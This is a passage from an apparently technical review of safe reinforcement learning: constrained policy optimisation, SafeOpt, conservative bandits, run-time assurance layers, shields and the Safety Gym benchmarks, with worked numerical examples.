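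A common way to solve the problem is to put a price ν on the cost (a Lagrange multiplier) and maximise J(π) − ν × (J_C(π) − d). After each round of learning, the software adjusts the price:

new ν = max(0, ν + η × (J_C(π) − d)),

where η sets the speed of adjustment. The price rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

For example, suppose a fast policy earns a reward of 10 per episode with 0.05 crashes, and a careful one earns 9 with 0.005 crashes. The careful policy becomes the better choice only when ν exceeds about 22. If ν starts at 0 and η is 10, each round with the fast policy adds 0.4 to ν, so the learner keeps that policy for 56 rounds. At 100 episodes per round, the learner crashes about 280 times before the limit changes its behaviour.

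Achiam and colleagues note that this method guarantees only that the final policy meets the limit. A high initial penalty weight makes the early policies more careful, but when they started it at 1,000 in two simulated tasks, it could reduce the reward substantially. A penalty weight that has fallen can also be too low for a skill learned later. One simulated four-legged robot roughly met its limit until it learned to run, after about 350 updates, and the penalty weight then rose too slowly to keep the robot within the limit.

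Their own method, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), is meant to keep every intermediate policy near the limit. At each update, it uses data from the current policy to estimate how a changed policy would affect both reward and cost. It then picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that have an estimated cost of at most d and lie within a trust region around the current policy. If δ is the limit on the divergence between the two policies, the true cost of the new one is at most

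d + √(2δ) × γ × b / (1 − γ)².

Here b is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses all later ones.

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and b = 0.01, the formula allows the cost to exceed the limit by 14. If an episode can contain at most one crash, the expected cost can never exceed 1, so the bound is useless. Reducing the possible excess to 0.01 with the same γ and b would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁹. Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that provably keeps the cost within the limit, as long as the initial policy meets it. They use CPO instead because this update's steps would be too small in practice.

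The bound assumes exact averages, but the software estimates them from samples and approximates the cost with a straight line. When an update overshoots and no nearby policy seems to meet the limit, the algorithm ignores reward and only reduces cost. According to *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020), this recovery is often difficult and may not always work well. Achiam and colleagues also add a safety margin to the cost, based on the predicted probability that the system will soon enter an unsafe state. In their simulations, CPO kept the constrained cost close to its limit, while the price method often overshot or undershot.

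The effect on learning speed depends on how strictly the limit applies. Liu (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, considers tasks with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. About SAH³/ε² episodes are enough to find a policy whose reward is within ε of the best and whose cost exceeds the limit by at most ε. This matches the known minimum for tasks with no limit. If the final policy must not exceed the limit, learning takes about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes, where ζ measures how much room the limit leaves. With 10 steps per episode and ζ = 0.5, that is 400 times as many (ignoring constants and logarithms). Even this stricter result concerns the final policy.

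*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) states that a system may perform poorly while it learns but must stay safe in every episode. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) compares algorithms that guarantee safe exploration, for which the amount of data needed also depends on the safety margin of the initial policy. If that policy barely meets the safety limit, the system can try little else without exceeding it.

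Under a limit on expected cost, a policy may enter any state, even the most dangerous one, if it does so rarely enough. But CPO searches only near the current policy, so it may never find a good policy that is very different. Suppose a robot can walk slowly and run steadily without falling, but falls at every speed in between. If it starts by walking, it may never learn to run.

### A safe set that grows from a known point

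In some applications every trial has to be safe. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) designed an algorithm for this case, called SafeOpt, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. One application is electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after an injury, where a bad choice of electrodes can cause pain and set back rehabilitation. Each setting x has an unknown value f(x), such as the strength of the muscle response, and the algorithm may only try settings for which f(x) is at least a threshold h. It needs at least one setting that people already know to be safe, and a Lipschitz constant L, such that f changes by at most L per unit of distance between settings.

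From the measurements so far, the algorithm calculates a lower bound ℓ(x) on f(x). A new setting x′ joins the safe set if some setting x that is already in the set satisfies

ℓ(x) − L × (distance between x and x′) ≥ h.

If the lower bound at the starting point is 1.0 above the threshold and L is 2, every setting within 0.5 is safe. The algorithm can then try a setting at distance 0.5. The safe set grows by another 0.3 if the lower bound there is 0.6 above the threshold, but by only 0.05 if it is 0.1 above.

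The safety guarantee no longer holds if L is set too low. If the function can change by 4 per unit, only settings within 0.25 of the starting point are certain to be safe. An algorithm that assumes L = 2 would still accept the setting at 0.5, where the true value could be 1.0 below the threshold.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance (99%, for example), every trial is safe and the algorithm eventually finds a setting whose performance is within ε of the best it can safely reach. Their bound on the number of trials grows with the number of reachable settings and with 1/ε², so halving ε at least quadruples the bound.

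Some of those trials serve only to enlarge the safe set. At each step, SafeOpt picks the most uncertain setting among those that might be the best and those that might extend the set. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) criticises SafeOpt for extending the set in all directions, even those already known to be worse. But without such trials, a learner can get stuck at a local optimum. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler method that always tries the most promising safe setting. That method sometimes got stuck because it didn't test the mediocre settings at the edge of the safe set that would have led to better ones.

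They also tried SafeOpt on film recommendations, where a film was unsafe if the user rated it below the average of all ratings. For one user, the algorithm started from *Return of the Jedi* and then recommended *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user had rated above that average. An algorithm without the safety rule explored more widely, and its fourth recommendation, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, was unsafe.

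The best setting the algorithm can safely reach may be much worse than the best one overall. Suppose settings from 0 to 3 and from 4 to 7 are safe, but those between 3 and 4 are not. An algorithm that starts at 1 will never try anything above 3, even if the best setting is 6.

The learner can get stuck even if all the values in between are safe. If the settings lie on a grid with a spacing of 0.1 and L is 2, the learner can infer that a setting's neighbour is safe only if the setting's lower bound is at least 0.2 above the threshold. A wide stretch where f is only 0.1 above the threshold therefore stops the learner. A second known safe starting point on the far side would solve the problem. Sui and colleagues conclude that one can't expect any safe algorithm to find the overall optimum. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) likewise aims only for the best setting in the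 largest safe set reachable from the learner's starting point.

### Where SafeOpt's lower bound comes from

SafeOpt gets its lower bound from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every setting x. The bound is μ(x) − β × σ(x), and the proof requires β to be large enough that the true function stays within β standard deviations of the estimate at every setting throughout the run. The formula for β depends on a bound on the function's norm, a single number that measures how large and how wavy the function is, given an assumption about how similar its values are at neighbouring settings.

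Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, knew of no implementation that calculated β in this way. Programmers had instead used a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. To test the effect of this, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function with β = 2, and 2,862 runs included an unsafe trial. None did when they used a valid formula and the function's true norm. When they kept the formula but set the norm to 2.5, a quarter of its true value, 1,338 runs included an unsafe trial, although the formula was supposed to keep the failure rate below 1%. The algorithm had a correct Lipschitz constant in these runs, so the failures came from the statistical model.

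Setting the norm very high can make the lower bound so low that no new setting ever qualifies. Fiedler and colleagues also know of no way to derive a usable bound on the norm from what engineers realistically know about a system. Researchers still assume one. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) assumes that the norm is known, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* assumes a known bound on it. According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), most practical applications still set β to a constant such as 2 or 3. This may make a system more cautious, but it often invalidates the proof. The review also mentions an application in which badly chosen settings of the Gaussian process led to safety violations.

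Fiedler and colleagues propose a variant, LoSBO, that removes the Gaussian process from the safety rule. If the measurement error can't exceed E, then a measured value minus E is a lower bound on the true value. A reading of 1.2 above the threshold with E = 0.2 gives a margin of 1.0, and with L = 2 the learner can again go 0.5 further. If L and E are correct, every trial is certain to be safe, and a poor statistical model can only slow the learning down. However, SafeOpt's proof that it finds the best reachable setting doesn't apply to LoSBO. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO fails to explore some unusual functions properly, though they encountered none in their experiments.

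LoSBO still needs a value for L, which can't be estimated from trials because those trials would already have to be safe. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* suggests using a sensitivity analysis or a simulation. If L comes from a simulation, the guarantee depends on how accurate the simulation is.

The proofs also assume that the function stays the same, and SafeOpt never removes a setting from its safe set. This is a serious limitation for a system that keeps learning in use. A dose that was safe for a patient in spring may be too high in autumn, but the algorithm would still count it as safe. The review describes two remedies, which are to build the expected change into the statistical model or to discard old data. After discarding data, the learner again needs a starting point that is safe under the new conditions.

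### A limit on total loss

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the reward of the option it chose. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to try out new versions of its website but can't afford to be more than 10% below its usual revenue at any point. The existing website is the baseline. If its expected reward per round is μ₀ and the allowance is α, then after every round t the learner must satisfy

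total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t.

With a baseline of 1 per round and an allowance of 10%, a learner that plays the baseline for 100 rounds has earned 100 and needed only 90, so it has a budget of 10. Each round with no reward uses up 0.9 of that budget, so the learner can go through 11 such rounds. It then still has 100 and needs 99.9. A twelfth would raise the requirement to 100.8, which is more than the learner has earned.

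The budget doesn't expire, so after 10,000 baseline rounds, the learner could go 1,111 rounds in a row without earning anything. That may be acceptable for a company's revenue, but if each round is the treatment of a different patient, good results for 100 people don't make up for harm to 11 others. Fiedler and colleagues therefore treat conservative bandits as a separate problem from the one SafeOpt addresses.

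Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, calculates a range of plausible average rewards for each option. It considers the option with the highest upper end and uses the lower ends to check whether choosing it would stay within the budget. If not, it plays the baseline. The requirement then holds after every round, with a probability chosen in advance. The proof assumes that average rewards don't change and that extreme random variation is rare. The algorithm doesn't need to know the baseline's average reward beforehand, because it can learn it with little extra loss of reward.

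The guarantee concerns expected rewards, so actual revenue can still fall below the limit by chance. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards the learner actually receives, but assumes that the baseline's reward is known and constant.

Researchers measure the loss in learning speed as regret, or how much less the learner earns than if it had always chosen the best option. With K alternatives and n rounds, the worst-case regret of an ordinary bandit algorithm grows like √(Kn), and the requirement adds a term of about K/(αμ₀), ignoring constants and logarithms. For four alternatives, a baseline μ₀ of 0.5 and an allowance α of 10%, this added term is 80, and halving the allowance doubles it. The term hardly grows with the number of rounds, so it matters less the longer the system runs.

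A cruder strategy plays the baseline until the budget can cover any later losses. This multiplies the regret by about 1/(αμ₀), or 20 in the example. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm that meets the requirement can do much better than theirs in the worst case. If rewards can change arbitrarily, the additional term in their analysis rises to about K/(αμ₀)², or 1,600 in the example. They don't know whether a better algorithm could avoid this increase.

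Given unlimited time, the learner can try every option, because each baseline round adds to the budget. With a deadline, it may run out of rounds first. If there are 1,000 rounds and the allowance is 0.1%, the whole budget covers only one round without reward.

Baseline rounds also give the learner little information about the alternatives. In *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), the reward depends on features of each action, and baseline data may reveal this dependence only for a limited range of actions. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that when actions also change the state of the system, the baseline may not rebuild the budget straight away. A normally reliable walking policy, for instance, earns no reward while the robot is lying on its back. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) mentions that a failed attempt can leave a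 robot in a state from which its original plan cannot continue.

### Learning several tasks together

A learner limited to cautious trials for safety may take a long time to collect enough data. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (Lin and Moothedath, 2026) uses data from each of T related tasks to help with the others. In its model, an action is a list of d numbers, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. Each task has its own unknown weights, but every task's weights are a combination of the same r patterns, where r is much smaller than d and T. For insulin, this would mean that patients differ in many details but a few underlying factors explain most of the differences.

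Their limit is stricter than Wu and colleagues' because it applies to every round separately. With a baseline of 1 and an allowance of 10%, each action must have an expected reward of at least 0.9. An action with an expected reward of zero is therefore never allowed, however many rounds use the baseline.

In the first phase, the learner mixes the baseline action with a small random variation. Lin and Moothedath calculate how large the random share can be without breaking the limit. The learner then estimates the shared patterns and each task's weights. In later phases, it chooses the action with the highest estimated reward for each task and updates the estimates after each phase. Lin and Moothedath prove that these later actions also meet the limit with high probability if there is enough data to keep the estimation errors small.

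Over N rounds, the regret is of order √(rNT), compared with dT√N if the tasks are learned separately. With the default values in their simulations (d = 100, T = 100 and r = 2), learning separately gives about 700 times as much regret, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The learner can therefore gain far more from sharing data than it loses through caution, but only if the tasks have the same few patterns in common. If a patient responds unusually, the software would fit that patient's weights to patterns drawn mostly from other people.

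The proof also treats the actions as random draws from a normal distribution. Lin and Moothedath acknowledge that this is restrictive after the first phase, when the learner chooses its actions deliberately. In a run of 10,000 rounds, the first phase lasts 100, so the assumption is doubtful for the other 9,900. During those rounds the learner also never tries an action just to learn more about it. If it underestimates a good action early on, it may never try that action and correct the mistake.

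## Proofs about an outer layer that learning cannot change

Unlike the proofs about exploration, a proof about a safety layer doesn't depend on how the learner chooses its actions, because the layer checks every proposed action and replaces any that would leave the envelope. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe such a layer as a function that takes the current state and the learner's proposed action and returns the action that the machine carries out. That action must keep the system safe and should otherwise be as close as possible to the proposed one.

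If the layer is correct, the whole system is safe with any learner. Engineers therefore don't have to verify the layer again each time the learner changes, which matters a lot for a system that updates itself several times a day.

### Switching to a fallback

The Simplex architecture combines a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that selects which of the two is in control (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025). Engineers first used the design to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running. In the usual version, they certify the monitor and the safe controller beforehand (*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2017).

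The untrusted controller can also be a person. Auto GCAS, a system on F-16 fighters, rolls the wings level and pulls up when it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before Auto GCAS recovered it.

Suppose a learner is driving a vehicle towards a wall at 20 m/s. "The vehicle has not hit the wall" is a poor test of safety, because a vehicle one metre from the wall at that speed passes it. Hobbs and colleagues therefore separate the states that break no rule now from the smaller set of states in which the system can go on obeying the rule. If the fallback is to brake at b, a vehicle at speed v needs a distance of

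v² / 2b

to stop. At 5 m/s², that is 400/10 = 40 m. The safe set consists of all states in which the wall is at least the stopping distance away.

The monitor predicts the state that the learner's action would lead to. If that state is in the safe set, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the vehicle brakes. The proof that the vehicle stays in the safe set does not depend on how the learner works. The vehicle starts in the safe set, an approved action keeps it there by definition, and braking from a safe state leads to another safe state.

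The monitor must also allow for movement between checks. If it checks every half-second and the learner can accelerate at 2 m/s², the vehicle may travel 10.25 m and reach 21 m/s before the next check. Stopping from that speed takes 44.1 m, so the monitor can approve full acceleration only if the wall is at least 54.35 m away.

Suppose the road is wet and the vehicle can brake at only 3 m/s². It needs 400/6, or about 67 m, to stop, but a monitor built for 5 m/s² still lets it get within 40 m of the wall before braking. If it starts braking there, it hits the wall at √(400 − 2 × 3 × 40), or 12.6 m/s (45 km/h). The proof is valid and the software met its specification, but the proof depends on the vehicle braking at 5 m/s², which it can't do on the wet road.

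Hobbs and colleagues warn that such guarantees are invalid when a real system differs significantly from its model. One remedy is to model a range of conditions and require safety in all of them. In this example, the layer would assume 3 m/s² on every road, and the vehicle would keep 27 m more distance than it needs whenever the road is dry. Another remedy is to monitor the assumptions as well as the state. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends a design in which the learner may act freely only while the assumptions behind its safety conditions hold. For example, a vehicle could compare the deceleration it expects from light braking with what it measures.

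For complicated machines, nobody can write down a formula for the safe set. The monitor can instead simulate the fallback from each predicted state and check that the machine ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that these checks can replace verifying the fallback in advance, because the machine can follow the last plan that passed if the fallback controller fails to produce a new safe one. In one case study, F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. The simulation has to be accurate, and its errors tend to grow the further ahead it runs.

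### The smallest correction

A Simplex monitor may let the vehicle approach the wall at full speed and then apply the brakes as hard as possible. This can wear out parts and alarm passengers. A control barrier function allows a more gradual intervention. It is a function h of the state x that is at least zero in the safe set and negative outside it. Let the system move according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action. In the form given by *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), with a constant α > 0, h must satisfy

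max over u of ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α × h(x).

The maximised expression is the rate at which h changes under action u. The condition means that some available action always keeps h from falling faster than α × h. At the edge of the safe set, h is zero and must not fall at all. Further inside, h may fall, but if it starts at h₀, it is still at least h₀ × e^(−αt) after time t, so it never reaches zero. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) proves a more general version of this result.

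At each moment, the layer solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_learner‖² subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α × h(x).

If the learner's action meets the condition, the layer passes it through unchanged. Otherwise, the layer substitutes the nearest action that does. This is projection again, applied to actions instead of parameters.

For the vehicle, h can be the distance to the wall minus v²/10, and the condition becomes

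acceleration ≤ 5 × (α × h/v − 1).

With α = 0.5 and a speed of 20 m/s, the learner may accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s² when the wall is 100 m away, but at 80 m it may not accelerate. At 60 m it must brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 m it must brake at the maximum of 5 m/s². If the learner proposes to accelerate at 60 m, the layer overrides it and brakes at 2.5 m/s². If the learner proposes to brake at 3 m/s², the layer does not intervene. A larger α makes the layer intervene later and brake harder. With α = 1, the vehicle could still hold its speed at 60 m.

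The optimisation problem may have no solution. For example, a truck close behind might make it unsafe to brake at more than 3 m/s² when avoiding the wall requires 5. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) derives tests that certify regions where a solution always exists, but only for systems with linear equations. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for when the layer finds no solution.

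Outside disturbances also weaken the guarantee. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a relaxed version of the safe set. If the original set extends up to a wall, the relaxed one may include collisions, so designers need to leave a buffer between the original set and the wall.

### Shields built from a formal model

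Some safety rules concern sequences of actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second and 0 to 1 litre flows out. The valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change, to limit wear. The learner's task is to save energy, and nobody knows exactly how energy use depends on the water level.

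They write the rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators for "always" and "at the next step". Software then combines the rules with a coarse model of the tank and treats the result as a game against the environment. A state is winning if the controller can obey the rules forever, whatever the environment does within the model. The shield permits an action only if every possible response from the environment leads to another winning state.

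The game for the tank has 602 states. The resulting shield keeps the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. A rule that checked only the next second would let the valve open at 97 litres, after which no legal action could prevent an overflow.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the rules and always leaves at least one action available. They also prove that it interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation no matter what the learner did afterwards.

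Both results assume that the model is accurate. If the inflow can reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres may raise the level to 102. The game is defined so that the controller wins whenever the real tank departs from the model, which means the proof offers no protection in those cases.

The model doesn't have to specify exact probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) lets each transition probability lie anywhere in a set that software can estimate from samples. Its shield allows exactly the policies that are safe enough under the worst probabilities in the sets. More data can narrow the sets and so allow more policies.

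### A shield that adapts

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, design shields that become more permissive as they gather knowledge. Experts write a safety model that contains unknown quantities and prove that a control rule is safe whenever certain bounds on those quantities hold. Software tightens the bounds while the system is running. Other designs adjust a shield's margin according to recent prediction errors.

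One of their examples is a train that must stop before a fixed point. Its actual acceleration is p × u + q, where u is the commanded acceleration and p and q are unknown. If the strongest braking command is B, the train can count on a braking rate of

(lower bound on p) × B − (upper bound on q).

With invented values of B = 5, a lower bound of 0.7 on p and an upper bound of 0.5 on q, this rate is 3 m/s², and a train at 20 m/s needs about 67 m to stop. If measurements later raise the bound on p to 0.9 and lower the bound on q to 0.1, the rate becomes 4.4 m/s² and the train needs about 45 m. The measurements change only the numbers in the rule for allowing acceleration.

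The experts state an invariant, which is a condition that must hold at every step. For the train, the stopping distance at the guaranteed braking rate must fit into the remaining track. The experts have to prove that the invariant implies safety, that every permitted action preserves it, and that at least one permitted action always exists. Tighter bounds must also never make the invariant stricter, because new knowledge could then turn a safe state into an unsafe one. The proof assistant KeYmaera X checks the proofs. In four case studies by Feng and colleagues, it proved 27 of 32 statements with little or no human guidance, and an experienced user could prove each of the others in under an hour.

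The bounds come from noisy measurements, so each has some chance of being wrong. In a second example, the unknown is the effect of the track's slope, which may change by at most k per metre. A measurement taken some distance away gives the upper bound

measured value + k × distance + noise margin.

If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s², a bound with an error probability of 10⁻⁸ needs a margin of 1.12 m/s². Averaging 16 measurements reduces the margin to 0.28 m/s², but some of them come from further away, which increases the middle term. A learned inference policy sets the number of measurements to combine and the allowed error probability.

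That policy keeps the total risk within a safety budget ε set by the designers. Each new bound that relies on noisy data uses up part of the budget, and once it runs out, the software makes no more updates based on noisy data. The main theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − ε, every state in the whole run is safe, whatever the agent does. It assumes that the environment fits the model and that the system starts with valid bounds in a state that satisfies the invariant.

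The budget has to cover all use of the system. A budget of 10⁻⁷ per trip allows up to a 10% probability that at least one of a million trips becomes unsafe.

The inference policy must choose which measurements to use before it has access to their values. Otherwise it could take many measurements, keep the most favourable and obtain a bound that is too optimistic. Similarly, the software never reuses a measurement in a later control cycle, because the agent's actions in between may have depended on it.

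The control policy and the inference policy may change without a new proof. The definition of safety, the form of the model, the assumptions about noise and the rules for calculating bounds stay fixed, and the true values of the unknowns must stay fixed too. Suppose the train learns on dry rails that it can brake at 4.4 m/s², and then it starts to rain. The bounds on p and q only tighten, so the shield would keep the shorter distance and the train could overshoot. The experts would have to include changing grip in the model and prove the rule again.

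Feng and colleagues tested the method in simulation. The table shows the average return (total reward) after training, and the average number of crashes during training without a shield. The fixed shield used the same kind of model but never updated its bounds.

| Task | No shield | Fixed shield | Adaptive shield | Training crashes with no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly route | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
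| Train on varied tracks, irregular slopes and precise sensors | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on varied tracks, smoother slopes and noisy sensors | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

Neither the fixed shield nor the adaptive one allowed a crash during training or testing. Without a shield, the trained agents still crashed in four of the five settings. In the train and aircraft tasks, adaptation recovered between about half and nearly all of the return lost to the fixed shield. The robot couldn't learn to cross the river with a fixed shield, but with an adaptive one it learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. The shield added less than 15% to the training time.

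The results average only three runs per setting, but the gains over the fixed shield are large. The absence of crashes is weaker evidence because the researchers built simulations that fit the model. It suggests that the software implements the theorem correctly, but not that a real railway would meet the theorem's assumptions.

### What it takes to make a layer that learning can't override

All these proofs assume that every command passes through the layer and that the learner can't alter the layer. In practice, the learner must have no direct connection to the brakes and no write access to the layer's code, limits or stored measurements. Separate memory is not enough if both programs share a processor, because a busy learner could delay the check. At 20 m/s, the vehicle travels 10 m during a half-second delay. The process that installs new versions of the learner also shouldn't be able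 to install new limits.

The layer needs reliable sensors. If a learned vision system reports that the wall is 60 m away when the true distance is 35 m, even a perfectly isolated layer will approve a fatal action, so the vision system is in effect part of the layer. Hobbs and colleagues recommend software that checks for missing signals and implausible readings. Auto GCAS doesn't activate if a system it depends on has failed. This leaves the pilot without protection, but with a faulty navigation unit it might otherwise roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground.

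Duplicating a component protects against random breakdowns but not design faults. *GURU* (2026) notes that a systematic software fault affects every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes the same point about learned components and applies the Simplex idea to perception as well as control. For example, a vehicle might compare its camera with a radar that uses a different algorithm.

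The fallback has to be safe where the system uses it. Stopping is reasonable in front of a wall but dangerous on a level crossing. An insulin pump can stop delivery for an hour or two to prevent hypoglycaemia, but a patient with type 1 diabetes can't go without insulin all day. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions", so the system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling. Two fallbacks can also conflict, as when climbing away from the ground takes an aircraft into a no-fly zone.

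People may still need to override the layer. Pilots can interrupt an Auto GCAS manoeuvre or turn the system off, and having this control made them trust it more. The learner must not have access to the override.

Someone also has to check the layer itself. A second layer added to check the first would need checking too, so Hobbs and colleagues favour logic simple enough to verify directly. They add that a safety layer brings extra cost, more components that can fail and more places to attack, and they advise against using a safety layer where a simple controller can do the job.

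### What the learner learns from corrections

Interventions change the data that the learner receives. Suppose the insulin controller proposes 11.7 units, the safety layer reduces the dose to 10, and the patient's glucose ends up on target. If the software records this as the result of 11.7 units, the good result will reinforce the original estimate. Over time, the controller's proposals could become more dangerous while the patient's results stayed good.

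Alshiekh and colleagues have the learner attribute the result to the action the system carried out. This doesn't settle what reward the learner should record for the action it proposed. A penalty teaches it to avoid unsafe proposals but doesn't guarantee that the final policy contains none. If the proposal earns the same reward as its replacement, the learner has no reason to avoid it. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training. Alternatively, the learner can choose from a list of safe actions, so that it never proposes an unsafe one.

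Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents with various layers and ways of reporting interventions, and tested them with the layer on and off. They conclude that an agent trained with a layer always risks becoming dependent on it. Layers that switch to a fallback at the edge of a predefined safe set helped learning the most. When they tried to replicate earlier studies of safe learning methods using fair comparisons, almost all of the reported improvements disappeared.

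Dependence does no harm while the layer works correctly. On the wet road, however, a learner that relied on the layer would drive at full speed until 40 m from the wall, while one that had learned to slow down by itself might stop in time. Recording how often the layer intervenes would help detect growing dependence, but it wouldn't reveal an error in the layer's model.

A layer can also help the learner. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), controllers learned both what command to give and how long to wait before the next one. The controller for a simulated pendulum achieved an average wait of 0.385 seconds with the layer, compared with 0.266 seconds without it. Two other simulated systems showed the same pattern. The experiment removed the layer's corrections together with the penalty for needing them, so it can't show which of the two helped.

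*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a learner trained with a safety filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints. But a filter that blocks safe actions can rule out the best safe policy. The low returns in Feng and colleagues' experiments with fixed shields are consistent with this.

### A fixed layer or an adaptive one

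The case for a fixed layer is that people can understand and check all of it. An auditor can read a rule such as "brake when the distance falls to v²/6", test it at any speed, and know that it will be the same next year. An adaptive layer's limit depends on everything it has measured so far. People also have to trust the code that updates the limit, and an attacker who tampers with the measurements could make a wet road look dry.

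Supporters of adaptive layers can answer that a fixed rule also rests on an estimate, which nobody revises while the system is running. The vehicle crashes in the rain if the estimate is too optimistic, while too pessimistic an estimate makes the layer intervene when there is no danger, and people may then switch it off. One pilot in a study of Auto GCAS thought that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

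A fixed layer can reduce this problem by offering a few approved settings. Auto GCAS, for example, has a normal mode and one with smaller margins for low flying. But someone has to choose the right mode, and a driver may forget to change it when it starts to rain. The design by Feng and colleagues also answers part of the objection about auditing, because the rule and the method of updating it are fixed and have proofs. An auditor still has to judge whether the assumptions about noise and constancy are realistic, because a proof assistant cannot.

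The better choice depends largely on how the unknown quantity varies. The weight of a truck's load differs greatly between trips but hardly changes during one, so a layer that measures its effect on braking can safely avoid a lot of needless restriction. Grip can change within a few metres on a patch of ice, so good braking on the last stretch of road is weak evidence about the next, and the layer has to keep the longer distance however much data it has collected.

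## Experiments with simulated controllers and robots

Experiments can show how well a limit works when the assumptions behind a proof hold only roughly, and how much the limit reduces performance. In a typical test, researchers give several learners the same simulated task, some with limits and some without. They record how much reward each earns and how often it breaks a safety rule.

### Safety Gym

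OpenAI released *Safety Gym* in 2019 to give researchers a shared set of safe exploration tasks. Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe its 18 benchmark environments in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In each one, a simulated robot pursues a goal while avoiding hazards. The layout changes at random in every episode, so a learner can't memorise a safe route.

Each task keeps reward and safety cost as separate numbers. The alternative is to subtract a penalty for each violation from the reward, but Ray and colleagues object that a designer can't tell beforehand which penalty will produce the required level of safety.

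The comparison included learners trained without a safety limit, to check that the tasks weren't safe by default. These learners earned high rewards while breaking the limits, so doing well at a task was not evidence of safety. Ray and colleagues were surprised that constrained policy optimisation (CPO) did poorly compared with methods that put an adjustable penalty on violations. In the original CPO experiments, the penalty method had been less reliable than CPO. The reversal suggests that rankings depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Rivalry between research groups is an unlikely explanation, since Achiam was an author of both papers.

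Later benchmarks, such as *GUARD* (2023), build on Safety Gym, and researchers still use its tasks to test new kinds of limit.

### A shield for hidden changes in dynamics

In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025) tested a shield that adapts to changes the robot can't observe directly. In each episode, the simulator drew new values for gravity, friction, mass, inertia and damping. Two simulated robots each performed four tasks, such as pushing an object to a goal or following a circular path without leaving a safe zone.

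The software predicts the robot's next state as a weighted sum of fixed functions, which a neural network learned beforehand. While the robot moves, the software refits the weights to recent data. On a slippery floor, for example, it soon predicts longer slides. The policy receives these weights as input, so the robot's behaviour adapts even though the policy's own parameters stay fixed.

When an obstacle is near, the shield samples several actions from the policy, predicts the result of each, and rejects those that leave too little clearance. It sets the required clearance by conformal prediction, a method that turns past prediction errors into a bound on the next one. In the basic version, the software sorts the last t errors from smallest to largest and uses the one at position

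(t + 1) × (1 − δ), rounded up.

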